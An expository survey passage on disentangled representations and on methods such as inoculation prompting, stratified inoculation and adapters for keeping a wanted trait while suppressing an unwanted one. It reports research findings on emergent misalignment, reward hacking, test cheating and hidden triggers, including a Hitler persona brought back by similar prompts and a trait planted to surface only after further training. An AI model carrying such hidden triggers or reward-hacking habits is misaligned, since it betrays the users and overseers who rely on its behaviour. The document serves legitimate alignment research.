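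This quantity has no simple formula for images, so Funke and colleagues train a discriminator on shuffled codes, much as FactorVAE does, but shuffle only within a group. For the menu, we would take the healthy dishes in a batch, exchange their style codes at random, and train the encoder until the discriminator can't distinguish the exchanged codes from the real ones. We would repeat this for the indulgent dishes, and again with the roles of health and style reversed. Since a batch of 50 contains only about one vivid healthy dish, the discriminator would have little to learn from.

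Funke and colleagues tested the conditional method on pairs of handwritten digits, each a three or an eight, with parts of the image hidden. In training, the two digits usually matched. Ordinary training and training with independent codes both did worse when the digits stopped matching, while the conditional method stayed fairly steady. They also used celebrity photographs in which most men smiled and most women didn't. An ordinary classifier misclassified 49% of the men who weren't smiling. The conditional method misclassified 25%.

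This method works only for attributes with separate categories, and training takes more computation as the number of attributes and values grows. Someone must also decide in advance which correlations the model shouldn't use. But the method still did better than the alternatives when many of the photographs lacked some labels.

Training objectives can sometimes use information from earlier time steps instead of labels. In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) study agents that learn to control simulated bodies from images. In these images, an object's colour is correlated with something that affects its movement, such as the position of a joint. Their objective conditions on the latent variable's previous value and the agent's last action, rather than on the true joint position. In theory, it should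 condition on the agent's whole history, but using one step made training faster and still worked well. When the correlation changed, agents trained this way earned 77% more reward on average, without further training, than agents trained with the base algorithm alone.

### Requiring only that every combination is possible

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, drop the requirement that latent variables be independent, and they use no labels. They require only that any value of one latent variable can occur with any value of another, however rarely, which is similar to the condition in Simon and colleagues' theorem. This condition is called *factorised support*. The *support* of a distribution is the set of combinations that can occur, and it is factorised if it includes every pairing of the individual values.

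To measure how far a code is from this, the method takes two latent variables at a time and forms every pairing of their values in a batch. It then calculates

penalty = largest value, over all pairings, of the distance to the nearest real code

The penalty is a version of the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two sets are. The encoder could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every picture the same code, but then the decoder couldn't rebuild the pictures.

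Suppose the code for a menu description has a 1 or 0 for health and a 1 or 0 for plainness. If all four cells of the table contain descriptions, whether 480 or 20, every pairing matches a real code and the penalty is zero. But if we remove the 40 exceptions, the only codes left are (1, 1) and (0, 0). The pairing (1, 0) is then a distance of 1 from the nearest real code, so the objective penalises the correct representation. It instead favours a code that merges the two factors into one number and holds the other number constant, because that code has no penalty and can rebuild the remaining 960 descriptions just as well.

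Rare cells can cause a milder form of the same problem, because the method uses one batch at a time. If we draw 50 descriptions at random from the full table, the batch has only about a 40% chance of including both a vivid healthy dish and a plain indulgent one. In the other batches, the method penalizes the correct code.

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models. They used the same formula as Träuble and colleagues to create correlations, but linked up to three pairs of factors at once, or linked one factor to all the others. The table shows median DCI scores for Shapes3D on uncorrelated test data, multiplied by 100:

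| Method | No link | One pair, σ = 0.1 | Two pairs, σ = 0.1 | Three pairs, σ = 0.1 | One factor linked to all, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| FactorVAE | 66.1 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 31.6 |
| Factorised support | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with factorised support | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |

Adding factorised support improved β-VAE's scores in every column but didn't fully disentangle the factors. If every latent variable mixed at most two factors, the score couldn't fall below 61, so at 47.9 some must have mixed three or more. Scores were much lower on the robot arm. With factorised support alone, they fell from 32.8 without correlations to 14.3 with three linked pairs, while β-VAE's fell from 25.6 to 11.6. The best settings there turned off the independence penalty.

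It's surprising that the method helped at all at σ = 0.1. The correlation is then about 0.94, and a mismatch of half the range is about 270,000 times rarer than an exact match. The formula gives every combination some probability, so the support is factorised in theory, but a real dataset would contain almost no examples of the most mismatched combinations. Roth and colleagues say that their method still depends on the tendencies of the encoder and decoder to find the right factors, which probably accounts for part of the result.

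The penalty can also help choose between models when there are no labels, since lower values on the training data were associated with better disentanglement on the test data. But a low penalty doesn't guarantee good disentanglement. Increasing β lowered the penalty by pushing the latent variables towards independence, but made disentanglement worse.

### Mixing two pictures

We can also test a code by recombining it. If one latent variable encodes only a strawberry's colour, we should be able to copy that variable from one strawberry's code into another's and still decode a plausible strawberry. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, train an encoder this way. Their method encodes two pictures, takes each latent variable from one or the other at random, and decodes the mixture.

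Training then uses two measures of whether the mixture is valid. A separate image generator, already trained on the dataset, pushes the new picture towards realism. When the encoder encodes this picture, the resulting code must also be closer to the mixture than to the codes of other pictures. Without this second requirement, the system could produce a realistic picture unrelated to the mixture.

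On Shapes3D without correlations, training only to reconstruct images gave a DCI score of 0.175. Adding only the realism requirement raised the score to 0.224, adding only the requirement to recover the mixture raised it to 0.597, and adding both raised it to 0.887. With both requirements, the average over ten runs was 0.837, compared with 0.723 for the best earlier method tested. On the robot arm, the scores were 0.458 and 0.337, respectively.

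The rule for mixing determines what the model separates. Attributes such as colour must stay in their own slots, since a strawberry needs exactly one colour, while whole objects can move to any slot. When Jung and colleagues used the rule for objects to learn attributes, the DCI score fell to 0.127. They also combined the two rules on scenes with several objects in one of four artistic styles. Swapping the style part of the code produced the intended style 96.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the best of three earlier methods.

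For correlated factors, Jung and colleagues report these scores on Shapes3D, averaged over three runs:

| Linked pairs of factors | DCI score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.837 |
| One | 0.798 |
| Two | 0.806 |
| Three | 0.801 |

In the setting Jung and colleagues call "0.1 correlation", 0.1 is the value of σ, as in Roth and colleagues' experiments, and the actual correlation is about 0.94. The small drop in score is therefore impressive. Failure would also show more clearly in the average with three correlated pairs than with one, because a model that completely mixed all three would score only 0.61. We still can't tell whether the model separated every pair, since Jung and colleagues don't report the pairs separately. Their scores also aren't directly comparable with Roth and colleagues', because they used a more powerful decoder and represented each factor with a list of numbers instead of one.

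The realism requirement could also discourage rare combinations. It relies on an image generator trained on the same training set, so if that set contains no large objects at small angles, the generator might push such a mixture back towards a familiar picture. The results suggest that this didn't do much harm here. But Jung and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee, and their method requires knowing in advance what kind of factors to look for.

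### Correlations hidden inside a label

A method that handles correlations between labels can still fail on correlations within a label, as in the earlier example where "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) proposes finding these subgroups during training. The method clusters the examples that share a label, requires the codes to be independent within each cluster rather than within the whole label, and repeats both steps as the codes improve.

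Clustering and enforcing independence can make each other worse. If a cluster still mixes the two kinds of walk, forcing independence within it blurs them further, which leaves the next clustering with even less information to separate them. In the paper's tests, repeating the two steps usually did worse than clustering once at the start. The full method learns a weight for each shuffled code so that the independence requirement does less harm. Where the weights differ within a cluster, the method uses them to decide how to split the cluster.

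The tests cover seven datasets. In the first two rows below, the researchers created correlations in the training data and reversed them in the test data. The other two use sensor data with natural correlations, and test on new people or new operating conditions. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Ordinary training | Independence given the label | Factorised support | New method |
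|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even coloured digits | 79.2 | 58.5 | 66.5 | 85.2 |
| Working dogs or pets | 55.6 | 53.0 | 46.8 | 68.3 |
| Human activities | 71.2 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 86.2 |
| Machine faults | 72.7 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 90.7 |

Averaged across the seven datasets, the new method was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training and 7.8 points more than the best competing method on each dataset. Of the older methods, independence given the label did worse than ordinary training on four datasets, and factorised support did worse on six. The researchers built the three image datasets to contain hidden correlations, which suits their method, but that can't explain the gains on the sensor data.

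### Are separated codes worth the trouble?

Much of this evidence comes from small artificial images. Shapes3D has six factors that its designers chose, and Jung and colleagues separated attributes in 64-by-64-pixel images. The experiments with faces, dogs and sensor data are more realistic, but most used labels. Without labels, a method still needs something else, such as pairs of images, a sequence of actions or the right rule for mixing.

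A more basic objection is that a disentangled code may not help with the task people care about. Träuble and colleagues' entangled model could already reconstruct unseen combinations of factors. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers doubt whether disentanglement helps models handle new combinations. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, adding factorised support to β-VAE made little difference to predictions of the factors when the correlation barely changed, but helped more with larger changes. On uncorrelated data, the improvement was 4% with plenty of labelled examples and 45% with few. That makes sense, because a classifier that needs only one latent variable has less to learn. But predicting the factors is the task most likely to benefit from separating them. Dunion and colleagues' agents are better evidence, because their reward came from controlling a body.

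*Multiple-Attribute Text Rewriting* (Boureau, Smith and colleagues, 2019) challenges the idea that changing a text's style requires a disentangled representation. Earlier systems tried to learn a representation of content that contained no information about style. Boureau and colleagues found that these systems didn't always achieve this, even with a discriminator meant to enforce it, and that they didn't need to. Their own system uses *back-translation*, rewriting a review with different attributes and then learning to recover the original from the rewritten version. It could control several attributes, including sentiment and product type, and the fully entangled version wrote better text.

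This result shows that controlling the attributes of the output doesn't require a disentangled code. A decoder that is given the desired attributes can learn to follow them even when the code still contains the old style. An entangled code may still be harmful in a classifier or in decisions that ought to be fair. The system also needs training reviews labeled with their attributes.

### Variety and scale

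More varied training data can sometimes separate factors that a penalty can't. Träuble and colleagues changed only the mix of pictures, keeping the methods and the number of training steps the same. As the correlation between factors fell from 0.77 to 0.15, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.13. The factors were still slightly correlated, so the data don't have to be perfectly balanced to reduce entanglement.

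But varied data alone weren't enough to produce disentangled representations in Jung and colleagues' experiments. The uncorrelated version of Shapes3D contains every combination of its six factors equally often, yet a network trained only to reconstruct its images scored 0.175 on DCI. The special objective made a large difference even with these ideal data, which fits Locatello and colleagues' theorem.

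The evidence on large models is mostly about their behaviour and doesn't settle how they store the factors. The image generators that Lei and colleagues tested did nearly as well on rare pairs of concepts as on common ones, without a special objective for separating factors. But their training captions name many of the factors, so they work as a kind of label. Size alone has been less reliable, since it didn't fix CLIP's colour mistakes or Tülu 3's unintended links.

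## How can a model be taught one trait without its companion?

A dataset can teach a model a useful trait along with an unwanted one. The invented menu descriptions, for example, teach it to write about healthy food but also to make that food sound dull. To keep the useful trait and drop the other, developers can change the examples, the prompts that accompany them, or the model's internal activity during training.

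The easiest change to the examples is to give some of them more weight. Each exception in the menu table is 24 times rarer than an ordinary description, so we can give it a weight of 24. An error on a vivid healthy dish then counts as much as 24 errors on plain ones, and all four cells have the same total weight, because 20 × 24 = 480. A classifier that looks only at style is now right for half of the total weight instead of 96%. Gradient descent previously learned the sum of the two effects 24 times faster than their difference, and now learns both at the same rate.

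Weights don't create information, though. Statisticians measure the cost of unequal weights with the *effective sample size*:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = (960 + 40 × 24)² / (960 + 40 × 24²) = 1,920² / 24,000 ≈ 154

The 1,000 weighted descriptions are about as informative as 154 balanced ones. Dividing 1,000 by the variance inflation factor of 6.5 gives the same number. In the linear model of sales, the ordinary dishes determine the sum of the two effects and the exceptions determine the difference, whatever their weights. Reweighting therefore doesn't change the uncertainty of the estimates.

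Reweighting makes more difference when a model can't fit every example or stops training early. If a large network memorises the 40 exceptions, its errors on them are close to zero, and multiplying those errors by 24 changes little. Reweighting also makes any peculiarity of the exceptions, such as too many salads, count 24 times as much.

Adding about 300 new exceptions to the original 1,000 dishes would let us estimate the effects on sales as precisely as 1,000 balanced dishes would.

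The examples have to be the right kind, however. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to standard questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question was about a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. The harmless recipes made poison rarer overall, but none of them contained fish, so nothing in the data separated fish from poison.

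### Rewriting the examples

If we can't find enough exceptions, we can write them. *Counterfactual data* consists of existing examples with one factor changed and the rest kept the same. For example, "Steamed broccoli" could become "tender broccoli, bright green and glistening with lemon", which is still a healthy dish. If we rewrote 460 plain healthy descriptions this way and added them to the table, it would have as many vivid healthy descriptions as plain healthy ones.

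This would help a model that writes or classifies descriptions, but it wouldn't help us explain the sales figures, because nobody knows how many portions a dish would have sold under its new description. A restaurant would have to serve the dish under that description to find out, as the Stanford dining hall did with its vegetables.

The method also depends on whether the writer can change just one factor. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, tested this with 2,000 Amazon reviews. They asked language models and three people to make each review completely neutral while keeping all its other information. They then trained classifiers on the rewritten reviews to see whether the original sentiment and the type of product could still be identified. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy for sentiment.

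| Who or what removed the sentiment | Accuracy for sentiment | Accuracy for product type |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original reviews) | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 94.5% |
| People | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Projection | 52.4% | 94.6% |

The figures for the language models come from their best prompts, which had them list the passages that conveyed sentiment before rewriting the review. The people rewrote only 152 reviews, so their results are too uncertain to rank them against GPT-4, but neither came close to removing the sentiment.

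Projection worked far better, but it changes the numbers that represent a review and produces no text. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues suspect that sentiment and content may not be fully separable in text. For example, a report that a camera broke after two days is negative however neutrally the reviewer words it. If the two can't be fully separated, the projected numbers might not correspond to any review that someone could write.

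These models are from 2023 and 2024, and erasing a factor is a stricter test than changing it. A description of broccoli only needs to be vivid instead of plain, not free of all style.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, used GPT-5.4-mini to build six sets of 5,000 paired answers. One answer in each pair has a wanted and an unwanted trait, and the other is a rewrite with only the wanted one. In one set, for example, the answers are in French, either entirely in capitals or with normal capitalisation. In another, they give some history of an extreme sport with either dangerous or safe advice. Other language models checked that each rewrite removed the unwanted trait, kept the wanted one and left the rest mostly unchanged. The researchers discarded pairs that failed, so we don't know how often the rewriting worked.

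Training on the clean answers alone mostly worked. The model trained on normally capitalised French used about as many capitals as it had before training. But some unwanted traits seem to have left traces. After GPT-5.4-mini rewrote one set of poetic answers as plain prose, a model trained on the rewrites still scored 19.6 out of 100 for poetic style, up from 7.1 before training.

### How many clean examples are enough?

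The same experiments give a rough idea of how many off-diagonal examples a language model needs. After training on 5,000 French answers in capitals, Qwen 2.5 wrote 90.5% of its letters as capitals. When 250 of the answers had normal capitalisation, the figure was still 83.0%. In the classification contests, the number of exceptions mattered more than their share of the data. The share may matter more for a model that writes text, because it also learns how common a trait is, and 95% of the answers in the mixed set were still in capitals.

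Another option is to keep only the 250 clean answers and throw away the rest. For some traits, this was nearly enough:

| Wanted trait | Before training | 250 clean answers | 5,000 clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself | 1.4 | 94.0 | 99.8 |
| French | 1.2 | 63.8 | 67.1 |
| Historical context | 2.0 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Technical terminology | 48.9 | 34.2 | 83.1 |

(The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how strongly the answers show the trait.)

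Training on 250 answers taught a model to introduce itself but not to use more technical terms. Repeating those answers until training lasted as long as it did with all 5,000 improved the scores for the wanted traits, but in some cases many of the model's answers became too garbled to score. The other 4,750 answers contain useful information about the wanted trait, and the remaining methods try to use them without teaching the unwanted trait.

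### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the answers as they are and changes the prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate it with maths answers that are all in Spanish and in capitals. Suppose we want the capitals but not the Spanish:

1. Add the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt.
2. Fine-tune the model on the unchanged answers.
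3. Remove the instruction and use the model as normal.

Without the added instruction, GPT-4.1 learned to write in both Spanish and capitals, and did so in ordinary conversations too. With an instruction that named Spanish, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction named capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

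The method also worked when the two traits never appeared in the same answer. After training on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, GPT-4.1 used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When Tan and colleagues added the instruction to the Spanish examples only, the model reliably answered in French.

The proposed explanation is that requesting the unwanted trait in the prompt reduces the pressure to learn it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Spanish a probability of 1% after an English maths question, and 98% when the prompt also contains the instruction. With the usual loss, the push towards Spanish is proportional to one minus this probability, so the instruction reduces it from 0.99 to 0.02. The push towards capitals stays the same, so the method in effect deliberately uses gradient starvation against the unwanted trait.

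Several results support this explanation. When a model was trained on insecure code, a prompt that described the behaviour kept it from becoming generally misaligned, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors in the code did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model to answer in Spanish whenever the prompt was "You are Bob", then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals with "You are Bob" as the only instruction. This kept the model from learning to answer in Spanish generally about as well as a prompt that named Spanish did. An equivalent prompt for capitals, "You are Alice", had a weaker effect.

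Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique in *Inoculation Prompting*. One of their datasets contains programs written only to pass the tests. Adding a request for this kind of cheating to the training prompts made the model cheat less later, and it still learned to code. The prompts that worked best were usually those that made the model cheat the most before training. Developers can therefore choose a prompt without training a model with each one, though the relationship is noisy.

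The technique takes almost no extra work, but the developer has to know which trait to name. Wichers and colleagues also found that it sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened its effect.

### When the prompt becomes part of the lesson

Inoculation can also appear to work when the wanted trait fades along with the unwanted one. If every training example contains the same instruction, the instruction is perfectly correlated with both traits, and the data doesn't show whether the model should write in capitals all the time or only when it sees that instruction. If the model learns to do so only with the instruction, both traits will fade when we remove the instruction. Inoculation would then look successful on a test that measured only the unwanted trait.

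This effect is called *conditionalization*. We can test for it by replacing the inoculation prompt with an irrelevant one, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." This sentence doesn't request any trait, so it shouldn't reduce the pressure to learn one. If the traits still fade when we remove the irrelevant prompt, the model has probably tied them to it.

A 2026 replication of seven inoculation experiments included this test. It also replaced the single inoculation prompt with up to thousands of rephrased versions, which makes it harder for the model to tie its behaviour to one exact sentence. The table shows how strong the evidence was for each effect:

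| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts weaken traits | Inoculation also weakens the wanted trait | Rephrasing restores the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | None (the traits spread more) | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
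| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Cheating on programming tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic arguments | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

For two pairs of styles, French with capitals and poetic with sceptical, a single fixed prompt almost completely suppressed the wanted trait. Using rephrased versions of the prompt restored that trait while the unwanted one stayed low. In most of the other experiments, rephrasing brought back the unwanted trait as well. With insecure code, it removed the protection against general misalignment altogether.

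The medical, code and reward-hacking experiments are hard to compare with the others because their "wanted" trait was a narrow bad habit and their unwanted trait was the broader misalignment that habit causes. Some of the prompts also requested exactly what the training answers did, which left the model with little to learn. Each result came from a single training run. The replication still concludes that inoculation mostly has a real effect of its own when it works well, but couldn't measure how much of each result came from conditionalization.

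Dubiński and colleagues found that when a model ties a trait to a prompt, similar prompts can bring the trait back, even if they mean the opposite. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, and used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the inoculation prompt. The biographical questions all requested an unusual answer format. When asked to use this format again, models trained without inoculation said they were Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation nearly eliminated this in most training runs when there was no system prompt. But the rate was close to 100% with the inoculation prompt and still substantial with "Never adopt any unexpected characters."

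Having the model write its own training answers helps somewhat. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, restoring the inoculation prompt led to general misalignment in 21.6% of its answers if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With self-written answers, milder variants of the prompt no longer triggered any misalignment. But the same change didn't help Qwen3-32B.

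An artificial word doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training prompts that contain a specially learned token. Every tested prompt that contained cues from training raised misalignment. Negated prompts and prompts with English synonyms in place of the token often raised it too.

### Stratified inoculation

*Stratified inoculation*, the method that Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose, adds the examples that are missing from ordinary inoculation. Suppose we want French without capitals. The possible combinations of prompt and answer are:

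| | French in capitals | French with normal capitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt requests capitals** | Ordinary and stratified inoculation | — |
| **Prompt doesn't request capitals** | — | Stratified inoculation only |

When the training data include both kinds of example, the responses are always in French but use capitals only when the prompt asks for them. The model can then learn that only the capitals depend on the prompt.

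The training set has 5,000 examples. Of these, 3,750 are mixed answers, which have both traits and always come with the inoculation prompt. The other 1,250 come from 250 clean answers, each repeated about five times. In an earlier account of the method, Dymkiewicz and colleagues give examples of the prompts used with the clean answers. Some are neutral ("Please act as a supportive assistant"), some are irrelevant facts about snow leopards, and others request lowercase letters or tell the model to reject the inoculation prompt. The last two kinds are meant to stop the model from writing in capitals whenever a prompt merely mentions capitals.

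The next table compares this with ordinary inoculation, which had the same 250 clean answers but gave them the inoculation prompt too. The scores for the unwanted trait are averages over six kinds of prompt that don't request it, including some that resemble the inoculation prompt:

| Wanted / unwanted trait | Wanted: ordinary | Wanted: stratified | Unwanted: ordinary | Unwanted: stratified | Unwanted: 5,000 clean answers |
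|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / flattery | 93.6 | 95.4 | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| French / capitals | 52.9 | 71.2 | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 67.9 | 81.0 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| History / dangerous sports advice | 76.7 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 87.9 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 82.9 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

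Stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted trait in all six cases and usually preserved more of the wanted one. The results were weakest for financial advice, where the model used fewer technical terms and gave far more harmful advice than after training on clean answers. Broader misalignment also fell, from 28.5% to 12.6% for financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% for sports and from 29.3% to 10.6% for medicine.

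Repeating the clean answers explains some but not all of the improvement. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them just as often with the inoculation prompt, the results were better than with ordinary inoculation but worse than with the stratified version.

Training on the 250 clean answers alone came closer to stratified inoculation than it appears from the table. For French, it scored 63.8 on the wanted trait, compared with 71.2 for stratified inoculation, and left slightly fewer capitals, so the mixed answers added only a little. They helped much more for history, raising the score from 40.0 to 83.0.

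The method requires sorting the answers into clean ones and ones with the unwanted trait. Mistakenly putting answers with the trait among the clean ones brought the trait back, while mistakenly giving clean answers the inoculation prompt did little harm. An answer should therefore count as clean only if the person or program sorting the data is confident that it is. The researchers knew which answers were clean because they had made them that way, and they introduced sorting errors at random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss the subtlest bad advice.

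Users can still get the unwanted trait by requesting it. With the exact inoculation prompt, the French model wrote 90.6% of its letters as capitals. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this effect by also pairing the inoculation prompt with some clean answers during training. The trait fell roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers among the examples with that prompt, so it was about half as strong when half of them were clean. They also trained models to show the trait mainly when the prompt contained a password, which a company could then block.

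### Removable adapters

Inoculation prompting needs a prompt that makes the model show the unwanted trait, which is a problem if the model refuses or isn't yet able to. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to a model and later removed. They train one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone and freeze it. With this adapter attached, they train a new one on the mixed data, then remove the frozen one. The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so training pushes the new one less toward learning it.

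One test trained the model on French written in a cipher, which moves the first letter of each word forward seven places in the alphabet, the second eight and so on, so that "bon" becomes "iww". The model never saw a French word in plain text during this training. With an adapter for the cipher attached, it learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher. An inoculation prompt that explained the cipher failed because the model couldn't follow the prompt to begin with.

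The adapters also left fewer hidden triggers. In models trained with inoculation prompting, prompts that resembled or negated the inoculation prompt brought back the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues found no new triggers of this kind with their basic adapter. This makes sense because nobody uses the frozen adapter after training, so users can't accidentally recreate it with a similar sentence.

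But the basic adapter also weakened the wanted trait more than inoculation prompting did. Versions that could learn to turn the frozen adapter down kept more of the wanted trait, but they also showed more of the unwanted one and some hidden triggers. On average over nine experiments, these adapters gave the best trade-offs the researchers found, but the uncertainty was large.

A control experiment suggests that conditionalization affects adapters too. A frozen adapter with random weights had almost no effect, as expected, but one trained on an unrelated trait weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait.

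### Training the model beneath the adapter

All the methods so far change what a model learns from one dataset. Another 2026 method tries to remove a link that already exists in the model, so that bad behavior it learns later won't spread. It first trains an adapter on bad medical advice, which makes the model misaligned on other topics too. It then freezes the adapter and trains the model underneath, the reverse of how developers normally use adapters.

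During this training, the model answers prompts unrelated to medicine. The adapter is attached in half of the batches, but the target is always the original model's answer. The model has to learn to cancel the adapter's effects on other topics and otherwise stay the same. Each round repeats this with a new adapter.

The experiment ran five rounds on Qwen2.5-7B. It then measured how misaligned the model became after new training on bad advice, both on the topic of that advice (narrow) and elsewhere (broad):

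| Bad advice about | Broad, before | Broad, after | Narrow, before | Narrow, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26% | 11% | 56% | 46% |
| Finance | 50.9% | 26% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| Extreme sports | 21.5% | 8.9% | 89.5% | 90.8% |

Broad misalignment roughly halved even for finance and sports, which the rounds had never included. The model still learned to give bad financial and sports advice as readily as before, so this method won't stop a model from learning the bad habit itself. We would expect both results if the method weakened the link between the narrow habit and the broader ones, instead of making the model harder to train in general.

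The same technique can also create links between traits. In another experiment, a model was trained to express a love of owls whenever an adapter made it misaligned. After further training on bad financial advice, the model named owls as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. After training on two other kinds of bad advice, the rates were 64.2% and 74.2%. Someone could use this technique to hide a behaviour until the model is trained further. The experiments are small, and nobody has yet measured what else the repeated training changes.

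### Hiding a concept during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, from 2025, works in the opposite way to inoculation. Instead of supplying the unwanted trait during training, it hides the concept from the model. Researchers first find the directions inside the network that represent the concept, then remove them from its activity throughout training. For a single direction **v** of length 1, each representation **h** becomes

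**h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**

The gradients don't pass through the removed direction either, so the model has to fit the data in some other way.

This method should work best where the network has already separated the factors, as the three invented layouts from the two-neuron example show. Suppose we remove "plain" and want to keep "healthy". If the two arrows are at right angles, the "healthy" arrow keeps its full length. If they overlap with a cosine of 0.8, removing "plain" turns the "healthy" arrow from (1, 0) into (0.36, −0.48), which has a length of 0.6, so 40% of the "healthy" signal is lost. If the arrows have merged, removing "plain" removes "healthy" entirely.

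The choice of which concept to block also matters. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a related experiment in which blocking internal features related to artefacts in the records improved a model's predictions of which patients would die, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. Nadaf's experiment with reckless speakers shows another risk, since blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

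In the comparison by Riché and colleagues, concept ablation did worse on average than both inoculation prompting and the adapters, but slightly better than inoculation prompting on the three traits that a prompt couldn't produce. They used their own implementation of concept ablation, and results varied a lot between traits, so the method may work better on some problems than it did on average.

### Choosing a method

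The best choice depends mostly on what the developer already knows and has:

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Labels for both factors and some exceptions | Noisier training | The model memorises the exceptions or learns their quirks |
| Collecting exceptions | Knowledge of which combinations are missing | Finding and labelling them | The new examples don't break the correlation |
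| Rewriting | A writer that can change one factor alone | Rewriting and checking each example | Traces of the old factor remain |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that produces the unwanted trait | Almost none | Similar prompts bring the trait back, or the wanted trait fades too |
| Stratified inoculation | The same prompt and some clean examples | Sorting the data | Bad examples get in among the clean ones |
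| Inoculation adapter | Examples of the unwanted trait | One more training run | The wanted trait fades |
| Training beneath an adapter | Examples of a habit that spreads | Several rounds of training | The narrow habit remains |
| Concept ablation | The concept's directions in the network | Finding and checking them | It also removes part of the wanted factor |

A developer with plenty of clean examples can train on those alone. For a developer with only a few hundred, stratified inoculation has the best evidence, but that evidence covers only traits that the researchers could separate in advance. The adapters are more promising when no prompt produces the unwanted trait.

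All of these methods require some idea of what the unwanted factor is. A 2026 experiment used a sparse autoencoder to look for it automatically, identifying the 200 latents that were most active in the training answers relative to the model's own answers. A language model then described these latents, set aside the ones that the wanted trait or harmless habits could explain, and wrote an inoculation prompt from the rest. In most cases, this prompt suppressed the unwanted trait in the data about as well as a human-written one. It did little against other bad traits that the model picked up indirectly, perhaps because the training answers didn't contain those traits, so the comparison couldn't detect them.
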